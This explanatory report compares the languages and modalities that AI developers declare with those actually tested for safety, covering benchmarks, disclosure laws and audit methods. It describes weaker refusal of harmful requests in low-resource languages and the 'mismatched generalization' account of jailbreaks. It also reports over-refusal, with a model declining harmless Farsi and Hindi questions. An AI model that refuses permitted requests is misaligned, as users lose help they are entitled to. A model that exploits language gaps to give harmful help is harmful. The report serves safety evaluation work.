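# Declared versus actual capability envelopes of AI models across languages and modalities

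## What a model's declared, tested and actual ranges are

The developer of a general-purpose AI model usually publishes which languages the model supports, which kinds of input it accepts (text, and often images or speech), and which uses it suits. Sometimes the law requires this. Before release, the developer also tests how the model responds to dangerous requests in some languages and with some kinds of input. The released model then works in many situations that neither the published account nor the tests cover. For example, it will often answer fluently in an unlisted language, though nobody may have checked how it responds to dangerous requests in that language.

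The unit for comparing these ranges is the condition, which is one combination of settings, such as Swahili, spoken input, a medical question and a single turn of conversation. Modality is the form of input or output (text, image, speech or video). Just twelve languages, three input modalities, five subject areas and two kinds of interaction give 12 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 360 conditions. An envelope is a set of conditions for which someone makes a claim about a model, or for which something is true of the model.

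### Four envelopes

- The declared envelope (D) contains the conditions that the developer says the model supports.
- The tested envelope (T) contains the conditions in which someone has measured the model's safety behaviour.
- The working envelope (W) contains the conditions in which the model is capable enough to be useful, whether or not anyone declared or tested them.
- The safe envelope (S) contains the conditions in which the measured rate of unsafe responses is below a stated limit.

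A coverage gap is a condition inside the declared envelope (D) or the working envelope (W) but outside the tested envelope (T). In set notation, the set of coverage gaps is (D ∪ W) \ T.

The safe envelope S includes only conditions that have been measured, so it always lies inside T. A condition outside T may be safe in practice, but it cannot count as safe until someone measures it. W and S also depend on chosen thresholds. From the same data, an auditor who accepts a 5% rate of unsafe responses will draw a larger safe envelope than one who accepts 1%, so the limit should be reported with the result.

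To measure safety behaviour, a tester sends the model harmful requests and classifies the responses. A refusal is a response that declines to help, sometimes with a reason or a lawful alternative. The unsafe-response rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a grader marks as harmful, so 12 harmful responses to 400 requests give a rate of 3%. The grader can be a person or a second language model, called a model grader here and an "LLM judge" in many papers. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so testers also send harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it reduces the working envelope. For example, a model that declines ordinary medical questions in Hindi is of little use for medicine in Hindi, even if it is safe.

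### The mismatches in Model M

Model M is an invented model used as an example from here on. Its developer declares support for 12 languages, including Hindi and Korean, and for text, image and speech input, which makes 36 pairs of language and modality. Suppose the developer ran safety tests only on text in five languages and on images with English questions. Six pairs then have a safety result and 30 have none. Counting subject areas and undeclared languages would add more untested conditions. The table shows five of Model M's conditions, with a 2% limit on the unsafe-response rate.

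| Condition | Declared | Safety tested | Working | Unsafe-response rate | Within the safe envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, text | yes | yes | yes | 1% | yes |
| Hindi, text | yes | yes | yes | 9% | no |
| Hindi, speech | yes | no | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Korean, speech | yes | no | no | unknown | unknown |
| Swahili, text | no | no | yes | unknown | unknown |

Spoken Hindi is declared but untested. The developer's documents list both "Hindi" and "speech", so a hospital choosing a model for its telephone line might reasonably assume that someone has tested the two together.

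The model works with Swahili text, although the developer never declared support for it. The developer can fairly say it made no promise about Swahili, but the declaration doesn't restrict what people do with the model. Swahili speakers will find that it answers them and will keep using it.

Korean speech is the reverse case, a declared condition in which the model does not work. The danger in such cases is that bad answers can look like good ones. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) gave five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tasks such as story-writing, translation and coding in about 200 languages, with explicit permission to decline. The models typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks but got a much smaller share right. Users can't settle the matter by asking the model, either. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked "which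 languages do you support?" in twenty different wordings, Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 languages. Only English remained on every list after a language-identification program checked the model's sample sentences.

The model works on Hindi text but is unsafe there. This is the only one of the four mismatches for which the developer already has the number that shows the problem. Large differences of this kind occur in real models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful training text and 43.9% in languages with little. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

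Models can have abilities beyond those declared for them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One model's official language list included only English, but it was capable in other languages. Cantonese was on neither model's list, yet both apparently understood prompts in it, although they rarely answered wholly in Cantonese. A language can therefore be within a model's actual range for reading but not for writing. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same point with Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model strong in Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese but still write the language badly.

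### Why the envelopes come apart

Much of the explanation is the order in which developers build a model. They first pretrain it to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages, and it picks up whatever languages the collection contains. Mukherjee and colleagues call the result "incidental multilingualism" because the ability is a side effect of the data rather than a goal.

Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using a much smaller set of examples and ratings. Part of this is safety training, which uses examples and feedback to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and take care with delicate ones. Developers can collect web text in bulk, but someone has to write, translate or generate safety material for each language and modality, and then check it. Safety tests require the same work again, plus graders who can read the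 answers.

Few developers publish language counts for each training stage. One exception is Apertus, an openly documented, text-only Swiss model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the pretraining text spans 1,811 languages and the post-training data 149, about one in twelve. The second figure includes all post-training data, so the safety data covers at most 149 languages and may cover far fewer. Apertus is an extreme case, since even the other broadly multilingual models the project names were trained on roughly a tenth as many languages. Training on some text in a language doesn't guarantee useful ability in it, so the model's actual range will be a good deal smaller than 1,811 languages.

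A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. One convention sets the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. French is far above it, at 4.3% of the archive's pages according to Vij and colleagues. Neither the number of speakers nor any single convention determines whether a language counts as low-resource. Farsi has more than 60 million native speakers, but Vij and colleagues class it as low-resource because language technology for it is scarce. In their exercise, one of the two models often refused harmless Farsi questions about intellectual property, which is an example of over-refusal.

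The idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than a model's abilities do goes back to at least 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named it "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*. They hypothesized that because pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety training data, a model keeps its abilities on unusual kinds of input where its training to refuse no longer works. They supported this with experiments on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since superseded, and argued that making models larger would not remove the problem and might worsen it.

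Research has the same imbalance as the training data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found the field centred on English, with very little work even on other languages that have plenty of text. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that safety training for models that take both images and text relies largely on a single language and does not sufficiently cover images combined with other languages.

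### Two meanings of "actual"

A model's actual range can mean the conditions in which it can perform tasks (its working envelope) or the conditions in which its safeguards hold (its safe envelope). A careless test mixes them up, because a model can fail to give harmful help through lack of ability, even where its safeguards don't hold.

A little arithmetic shows how. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the model understands and could answer, and *r* the share of those that it refuses. If a request beyond the model's ability never produces a harmful response, the unsafe-response rate is

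u = a × (1 − r).

In English, Model M understands every request and refuses 99% of them, so u = 1 × 0.01 = 1%. In Lao, say, it understands 5% of requests and refuses 80% of those, so u = 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. Both languages pass the 2% limit with the same score, although the model is twenty times as likely to help with a request it understands in Lao as with one in English. If the next version understands 90% of Lao requests but, with no new safety training, still refuses only 80% of those, u rises to 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%, because better comprehension exposes a weakness in refusal that already existed.

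In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) found something close to this pattern in a real model. They paired short questions with photographs that made the questions dangerous. They classed a harmless answer as "safe by design" if the model recognised the danger, and "safe by accident" if it misread the question, asked for needless clarification or produced nonsense. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of 200 questions in both English and Arabic, but 82.0% of its Arabic answers were safe by accident, compared with 5.0% of its English answers.

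Excluding answers that were safe by accident, six of the remaining 190 English answers were unsafe (about one in thirty), compared with six of the remaining 36 in Arabic (one in six). The ratio is rough because six is a small count and only one native speaker labelled each language, but the equal headline figures clearly don't show that the model was equally safe in both. In Hindi, 36.5% of the model's answers were unsafe and 56.0% were safe by accident. GPT-4o, which understood far more, gave no unsafe answers to these questions in any of the eleven languages. Weak understanding and weak safeguards therefore need not occur together in every model, though the questions were deliberately simple and harder ones might have revealed differences between languages.

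Newer evidence agrees, but also suggests that models can give fewer harmful responses in some languages because they understand less, not because they refuse more. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, sent ten models harmful requests in seven languages, each with a web page that the model could fetch. Among four small models, the average share of harmful responses after fetching the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A model separated refusals from failures and no person checked its labels, so the exact split is uncertain, but a separate comprehension test supports the same explanation. When asked to summarise the goal of each request, the four models succeeded on 99.2%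 of the English requests and on between 10.0% and 48.4% in the other four languages.

On requests in those four languages that the small models could not summarise, 53.7% of responses were still harmful, excluding copyright cases, which complicates the formula's assumption. This may be because the fetched page was in English and directly helped the harmful purpose. Inability therefore gives some protection against harm, but it is unreliable, and a tool that supplies the missing content can remove it. In every language, most of the larger models' harmless answers were real refusals.

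### The bare model and the deployed product

All four envelopes also depend on whether the tester queried a bare model, which is the trained model by itself, or a deployed product. A deployed product, such as a chat application, adds standing instructions, filters and often a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a public safety test run by an industry consortium, lists bare models and complete systems separately for this reason.

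Output moderation can raise a model's safety grade. In MLCommons's English-language results for 2024 models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large both earned "Fair" without it and "Good" with it. "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Good" means between half and 1.5 times as many. MLCommons cautions that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the system is safe.

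A guard model has its own declared and tested envelopes. PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's report 119, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind such tools relies substantially on machine translation of English safety examples. If a company adds a guard model to Model M that works well in Hindi and poorly in Swahili, the product's rate may fall below the 2% limit in Hindi but stay about the same in Swahili. If the developer also releases Model M's weights, anyone can run the model without the guard, and its rate in Hindi is again 9%.

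## Reading what developers declare

Developers rarely declare a model's capability envelope in one place. The languages may be in a system card (the long document that describes a model and its tests at release), the input types on a page for programmers, and the permitted uses in a separate policy. Anyone comparing the declaration with the tests has to gather these documents and copy the exact wording, because the declaration's meaning depends heavily on words like "supports". The law now sets a minimum for what developers of the largest models must declare.

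### California's transparency report

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in a database of AI laws, applies to "frontier models": general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Before or at the same time as releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The required contents are:

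- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the output modalities the model supports
- the model's intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A system card or model card that contains these items satisfies the requirement, so there may be no separate document to look for.

A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of the model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving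 expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Suppose Model M is large enough for the law to apply and produces only text. Its developer could meet the language and modality requirements with one line naming the 12 languages and another reading "output: text". The developer need not mention that the model accepts images and speech, because the law covers only output modalities. A hospital that wants to use the model on a telephone line could read the transparency report and not learn that the model accepts speech.

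The law also doesn't require developers to test the languages they list. It doesn't define "supported", so a developer may list Hindi because it measured the model's Hindi thoroughly, because an employee tried a few sentences, or because the training data contained some Hindi. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments need not name the languages of the test prompts, so a reader can't tell whether every assessment was done in English.

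The rule against false statements bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule does not cover an exaggerated list of languages unless the exaggeration bears on catastrophic risk, though general law on deceptive marketing may still apply.

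The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers and go up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. A large developer that left out the languages would risk a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. It is less clear whether an incorrect list would count as the same failure.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Legislators had by then removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, simplified the disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. This fits awkwardly with the act's opening findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Developers must list the languages a model supports, but they can apply quite different standards of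 support, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

### The EU, New York and New Delhi

Annex XI of the EU AI Act (2024) lists the technical documentation that the provider of a general-purpose model must keep. The list includes the modality and format of inputs and outputs, and the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, but it has no entry for supported languages. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign as one way of showing that they comply with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form with separate entries for input and output modalities.

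Providers of the most powerful models, classed as having "systemic risk", must also document how they evaluated the model and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty. Regulators can request the documentation, and companies that build on the model receive a version of it, but the public may never see it. A hospital that buys a telephone service built on Model M should therefore ask its supplier for the documentation the developer provided.

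California's rules cover languages and outputs, while the EU's cover inputs and outputs. Neither requires developers to declare combinations of language and input, such as spoken Hindi.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days in most cases. Legislators amended the New York act after first passing it, to bring it closer to California's law, so the amended text is the one to use for checking disclosure requirements. Faster reporting could alert the state sooner after a serious failure in an untested language.

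The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments deal with languages most directly, though they are voluntary. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The companies behind them include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and India's Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*. Under the second of the two commitments, the companies will work with governments and local groups to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluation in underrepresented languages, but they remain free to choose their tools and methods (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026).

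Readers differ on how much this promises. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a clear but nonbinding requirement that companies conduct multilingual evaluations. The Indian ministry's wording, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), is weaker because it refers to collaborating to build the means of evaluation. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by helping to create a Swahili dataset without publishing a Swahili result for its own model.

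### What current declarations contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and covers the model's languages in two sentences. The first describes Claude as multilingual and typically responding in the user's language, and the second is "Output quality varies by language." A third sentence limits output to text. The passage doesn't list inputs, but the capabilities chapter has sections on multimodal tasks and computer use, which imply that the model accepts images.

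A declaration like this doesn't define which languages are supported. A Lao speaker can reasonably assume Lao is included but can't tell whether it is one of the languages in which quality drops. SB 53 doesn't specify whether calling a model "multilingual" counts as stating "the languages supported". Developers often publish language lists elsewhere, so an auditor should search their other documentation before recording that no list exists.

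The card's table of contents lists multilingual performance in the capabilities chapter, under two question-answering tests called GMMLU and MILU. The headings in the safeguards chapter name kinds of harm, such as self-harm and child safety, and kinds of interaction, such as single-turn and multi-turn, but no languages. Developers usually list a safety test's languages in the description of its method, if they list them at all, so the auditor has to read each description to check whether Anthropic tested safety in languages other than English.

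Results also depend on which configuration the developer tested, so the auditor should record the configuration beside every result. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted users and has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos. It found that the safety instructions it adds on its chat site, claude.ai, improved the handling of harmful requests.

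OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and image as inputs and text as the output, and recommends the model for complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research and document creation. OpenAI also has a Swahili version of its launch page, under the same title. The translation is weak evidence that the model works well in Swahili and no evidence that it was tested for safety in Swahili, though a reader could reasonably take it as a sign that the model is meant for Swahili speakers. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

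Google's cards also separate inputs from outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a July card for a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, with "interleaving possible", and text as the output. If users can mix the four input types freely, the declared envelope grows from four kinds of request to 2⁴ − 1 = 15, not counting differences in language.

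Cards from one developer can also differ from year to year. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was giving more information than before about training data, distribution and intended uses. An older card may lack a detail only because the format had no place for it. For some models the relevant safety material is in a separate document, such as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has chapters on weapons and cybersecurity risks.

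Google's description of the open-weight Gemma 4 family, reproduced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 E4B it assistant*, has one sentence on languages. It claims "multilingual support in over 140 languages", a total that leaves much unspecified. All the models in the family accept text and images, but only three sizes accept audio. The largest of the named sizes, covered in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, does not accept audio, although the family description mentions it.

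For the E4B size, which accepts audio, 140 languages and three input types make 420 pairs, compared with Model M's 36. It is unclear from the sentence whether the 140 applies to speech as well as text, and whether it counts languages in the pretraining data or languages in which the developer trained the model to converse. The last two counts can differ greatly. Apertus had 1,811 languages in its pretraining data and was trained to converse in 149.

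| Model | Declaration | What the declaration leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Multilingual, with quality varying by language; text output only | Which languages, and where quality drops |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Text and image input; text output | Which languages, in messages and in text inside images |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind) | Text, image, video and audio input, mixed if wished; text output | Which spoken languages, and which mixtures have a safety test |
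| Gemma 4 E4B (Google DeepMind) | Over 140 languages; text, image and audio input; text output | Which 140, and whether the figure covers speech |
| Model M (invented) | 12 named languages; text, image and speech input; text output | Which of the 36 pairs have a safety test |

When recording the declared envelope from documents like these, it helps to mark each language as explicit, implied or absent. A claim is explicit if the developer names the language, and implied if it rests on a translated page, a total number of languages or a word like "multilingual". Both are worth auditing, since users act on both, but a published audit should report them separately because a developer can reasonably dispute an implied claim.

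### "Supports", "evaluated in" and "safe in"

Suppose Model M's documents contain the sentences "Model M supports Hindi", "We evaluated Model M in Hindi" and "Model M is safe in Hindi". These sentences place Hindi in different envelopes, though they can sound like the same assurance.

If a developer says that a model "supports" Hindi, Hindi is in the declared envelope, on the developer's word. "Evaluated in Hindi" means that someone ran a test, but the test may have measured ability. A good score on Hindi exam questions is evidence that Hindi belongs in the working envelope, but it has no bearing on whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Hindi is in the tested envelope only if someone has measured the model's safety behaviour in Hindi, and even then the result may be bad, as it was for Model M.

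A developer that calls a model "safe in" a language is making a claim about the model's safe envelope. To check it, a reader needs the measured rate, the limit, the number of requests, how the developer graded the answers, and the model's version and configuration. The claim applies only to the conditions tested, so a result for typed Hindi doesn't cover spoken Hindi.

Readers often take "evaluated in" to mean "safe in", especially when a developer reports that its tests found no problem. OpenAI cautioned against a similar inference in a note it added six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The note concerns tests of how well the model's alignment generalises, and in it OpenAI wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

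Totals cause a different problem, because the reader sees a real measurement but can't see which languages produced it. The table gives invented results for two versions of Model M in the five languages its developer tested. The other three languages each have a rate of 1% in both versions.

| Language | Harmful requests sent | Harmful responses, old version | Harmful responses, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
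| English | 3,000 | 60 (2%) | 30 (1%) |
| Hindi | 200 | 14 (7%) | 18 (9%) |
| Three others | 1,200 | 12 (1%) | 12 (1%) |
| Total | 4,400 | 86 (2.0%) | 60 (1.4%) |

The developer could truthfully announce that harmful responses fell by 30% and that the overall rate is within the 2% limit, even though the rate in Hindi rose and is far above that limit. The improvement comes entirely from English, which accounts for more than two thirds of the requests. If each language counted equally, the average rate would rise from 2.4% in the old version to 2.6% in the new one.

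Comparisons between a model and its predecessor need the same care. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. This could be true in every language or only on average across languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends against a single aggregate score and advises developers to break results down by language, dialect or script where relevant, category of harm, the method testers used to elicit harmful answers, and how much the graders disagreed.

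A developer's statement that a model was "evaluated in 12 languages" might mean 1,000 questions in each, or 11,000 in English and a handful in each of the others. Without the number of questions per language, the reader can't tell whether the model was properly tested in each one.

### How much a developer should declare

Developers have reasons to keep declarations short, most obviously cost. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing for dangerous capabilities in a new language requires both native fluency and expertise in a field such as chemistry or biology, and it lists the shortage of people who have both among the main obstacles.

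There are security reasons too. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can contain dangerous details, and each translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them adds a risk of a leak. Export-control law may also restrict who can read them. Publishing the questions can spoil a test, because they may end up in later models' training data. The Forum says it is increasingly standard to keep advanced weapons and cyber tests private. A table of failure rates by language might also direct attackers to the weakest one.

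Frequent releases make detailed declarations harder to keep current. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), 69 days after the date on the Fable 5.1 card. A table of results by language for the September model would have described a superseded version by mid-November. A developer that had to repeat every measurement before each release would either release less often or test less deeply.

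Most of these are reasons against testing in more languages or publishing the test questions. They are much weaker reasons against naming the languages already tested. The developer has that list, and it would take up a few lines in a 200-page card. Putting a date and model version beside each result would solve much of the problem of outdated results, since readers could see which ones came from an earlier model.

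The worry about attackers is more serious, but an attacker can try one request in a dozen languages in an afternoon. The hospital would need to write, send and grade several hundred harmful requests in Hindi to measure the rate that Model M's developer already knows. Secrecy probably hinders honest buyers more than attackers. Weapons are the likely exception, because a single success could do so much harm, and withholding the rates for individual languages there seems reasonable. SB 53 already allows a developer to redact its published documents for public safety if it describes the nature of the redaction, gives the reason for it, and keeps the full version for five years. A developer could likewise disclose that it ran a test in Hindi while withholding the score.

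The Frontier Model Forum favours common disclosure norms under which developers publish their methods and aggregate results but keep sensitive items private. It also advises against a single aggregate score. Developers can follow both recommendations by combining results across questions within each language and publishing one figure per language.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that companies should regularly publish detailed data from their evaluations and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. They also want independent evaluators, because some current access schemes let the company choose who examines its model. In their view, testing a language as a whole is too coarse. For instance, someone who plans to offer reproductive health information in Tagalog needs a test of that subject in Tagalog that reflects conditions in the Philippines.

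That standard would be unworkable if applied to everything. Few readers would get through a table of 360 conditions, even if Model M's developer could afford to fill it. But a grid of 12 languages against three input types, with each pair marked as tested or untested, would fit on half a page. The hospital could see from it that nobody has tested spoken Hindi.

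## Checking what existing safety tests cover

Before marking a language as tested in such a grid, an auditor needs to know how many test prompts were in that language, who wrote them, and whether a native speaker ever read them. Developers often support a claim such as "evaluated in 14 languages" with a public benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts that anyone can run.

### What the benchmarks contain

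The table shows five multilingual safety benchmarks. The totals come from *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own benchmark with earlier ones. Most of the figures for single languages come from *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), an audit of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French.

| Benchmark | Languages | Total entries | Entries in one language | Origin of the text |
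|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 3,000 | 315 (Swahili) | Human translation from English |
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 | about 2,800 (French) | Translation, then proofreading |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8 | 8,000 | about 900 (French) | Native speakers |
| RTP-LX | 28 | 38,000 | about 1,100 (Swahili) | Transcreation |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 | 3,750 (average) | Native, translated and transcreated |

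A multilingual safety benchmark can have many prompts but few distinct questions. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. XSafety's 28,000 entries likewise come to about 2,800 distinct questions. Aya Red-teaming has fewer prompts per language, but native speakers wrote them, and each is labeled by whether the harm is global or local.

LinguaSafe combines text collected in each language, plain translations, and transcreations, which are translations that also adapt the content to the target culture. Only two of its languages, Malay and Bengali, count as low-resource, and it does not cover Hindi, Hausa or Swahili.

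The quality of "translated" tests can vary widely. Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay items in samples of unrefined machine translation. Automatic correction followed by human revision cut those rates to 12% and 3%.

Secondary descriptions of how a benchmark was translated aren't reliable. Ning and colleagues describe MultiJail and XSafety as machine-translated, but Onuoha and colleagues report that MultiJail was translated by humans and XSafety was proofread. An auditor should settle such conflicts by checking the benchmark's original documentation.

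### The record for one language slice

Onuoha and colleagues audit multilingual datasets one language slice at a time. A language slice is the part of a dataset that is in one language, so a dataset with both Hausa and Swahili gets two records. One slice may have been translated by professionals, while another, added in a later release, was translated by a machine and checked by a single reviewer.

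Each record has 31 fields in seven groups:

- identification: the dataset's name, version, paper, repository and authors, and the models tested on it
- language coverage: the languages, their resource level, and whether the dataset has one language or several
- provenance: how the slice's text was made, the direction of any translation, and the evidence for both
- harm coverage: the harms included, the harms missing, the dataset's own labels word for word, and whether the harms are global or local
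- annotation and culture: the annotators, their number and background, native review, agreement between annotators, dialect, script, and code-switching (mixing languages within one message)
- characteristics: the format, the size of the slice, the source of the text, and what counts as one entry
- usability: the licence, access, public annotation guidelines, and any results reported for the language

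Three further fields hold the auditor's decision to include, exclude or flag the slice, the reasons, and any concerns about quality.

Native authorship and native review need separate fields because a slice can have either without the other. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) machine-translated English prompts into seven African languages, and native speakers then corrected the translations. For *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark of four West African languages, one author wrote the Hausa prompts directly, but no native speaker reviewed them independently.

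Datasets also label harms in incompatible ways, so Onuoha and colleagues map all the labels to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Keeping the original labels lets anyone who disagrees with the mapping redo it.

### Which evidence to trust, and how to count

The auditor first reads the paper's methods section and per-language tables, then the repository or dataset card, and then opens the released files and counts their contents. If these sources disagree, the auditor relies on the paper's tables for how the data was made and on the released files for what is available.

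This order changed several of the audit's own entries. Onuoha and colleagues had first recorded one dataset as covering Hausa, based on a plausible description elsewhere. The repository's language list did not include Hausa, and its version history showed another language they had missed. Two datasets that secondary descriptions implied were native-authored were machine translations from English.

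Three rules prevent double counting:

1. A dataset counts once, however many of its slices are in the audit.
2. A study that reruns existing prompts is evidence about the original dataset, not a new one.
3. A dataset made by merging and relabelling older ones counts once, and the auditor records the sources so as not to count their items again.

The third rule matters most for Swahili. One political hate-speech dataset has 101,014 labelled items, but it combines three older collections that the audit had already covered. Counting those items as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data.

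Under these rules, 21 named resources became 20 datasets with 25 slices: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. The 20 include NaijaOffens, whose repository lists 17,150 annotated tweets that nobody can download. The paper elsewhere describes this dataset as dropped, so 19 is the better figure for anyone looking for usable data.

### A headline claim reduced to Hausa

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in 10 African languages, built from queries by 155 experts such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. A developer that used it could truthfully claim to have evaluated a model in 10 African languages on tests derived from experts' questions. For Hausa, each check weakens that claim.

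1. Size. Of the 2,307 test items, 278 are in Hausa. Each item pairs a policy, which is a set of rules for an AI assistant, with a conversation in which the assistant follows or breaks the rules.
2. Authorship. The experts wrote 8,091 queries in seven languages for an earlier Google-led project, and UbuntuGuard uses some of the English ones. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each query, two other models wrote the conversations, and Google Translate put everything into Hausa. Nobody wrote any of the test items in Hausa.
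3. Review. One native speaker checked 20 Hausa pairs to help set the quality threshold. With only one reviewer, there is no agreement between people to report.
4. Translation quality. An automatic scoring method gave the Hausa conversations an average of 93.31 out of 100 and the policies 66.37. The threshold was 70. The team discarded any test pair in which either half fell short, which cut the Hausa test set from 468 pairs to 278. It didn't score the 1,656 Hausa entries meant for training.
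5. Harms. The Hausa items all concern Nigeria and cover four of the benchmark's five themes, which are misinformation, public interest, stereotypes, hate speech and expert advice. Self-harm is not a theme.
6. Task. The items test whether a model can tell that a conversation breaks a written policy, which is a guard model's job. They don't test whether a chat model refuses a dangerous request.

The claim rests on 278 machine-written, machine-translated items about Nigeria that test whether a model can spot a broken rule in Hausa. This is useful evidence for choosing a guard model, but it isn't enough to include Hausa in a chat model's tested envelope.

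Onuoha and colleagues treat Hausa's average policy score of 66.37 as their strongest evidence that quality falls with a language's resources, because Swahili went through the same pipeline and scored 93.30. The team discarded none of the 435 Swahili test pairs. The comparison is informative but less controlled than they suggest. The Hausa average was calculated before the team discarded the weak policies, and every remaining test pair passed. The English originals also differed, since the Hausa items came from Nigerian queries and the Swahili items from Kenyan ones. Igbo and Yoruba, the other two Nigerian languages, also scored below 70 on policies.

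Abdullahi and colleagues say they also removed languages whose average fell below the threshold, but they removed only Tumbuka, which scored almost zero. Six of the ten remaining languages average below 70 on policies. Ewe scored 95.33, higher than Swahili, though no Ewe speaker helped set the threshold. The Ewe translations may be good, or the scoring model may be too weak in Ewe to detect errors.

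### Results for three languages

The audit checks for six kinds of gap and rates most of them as none, mild, moderate or severe. It records a quality gap only where a single study reports comparable measurements for at least two of the three languages.

| Kind of gap | What the auditor looks for | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Translated or synthetic text, especially if described as native | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
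| Annotation | Missing or low agreement between annotators | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access | Unreleased, restricted or unlicensed data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm categories | Harms with no native data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Reuse | The same text in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | A lower score than another language in the same study | Policies 66.37 | Policies 93.30 | No comparison |

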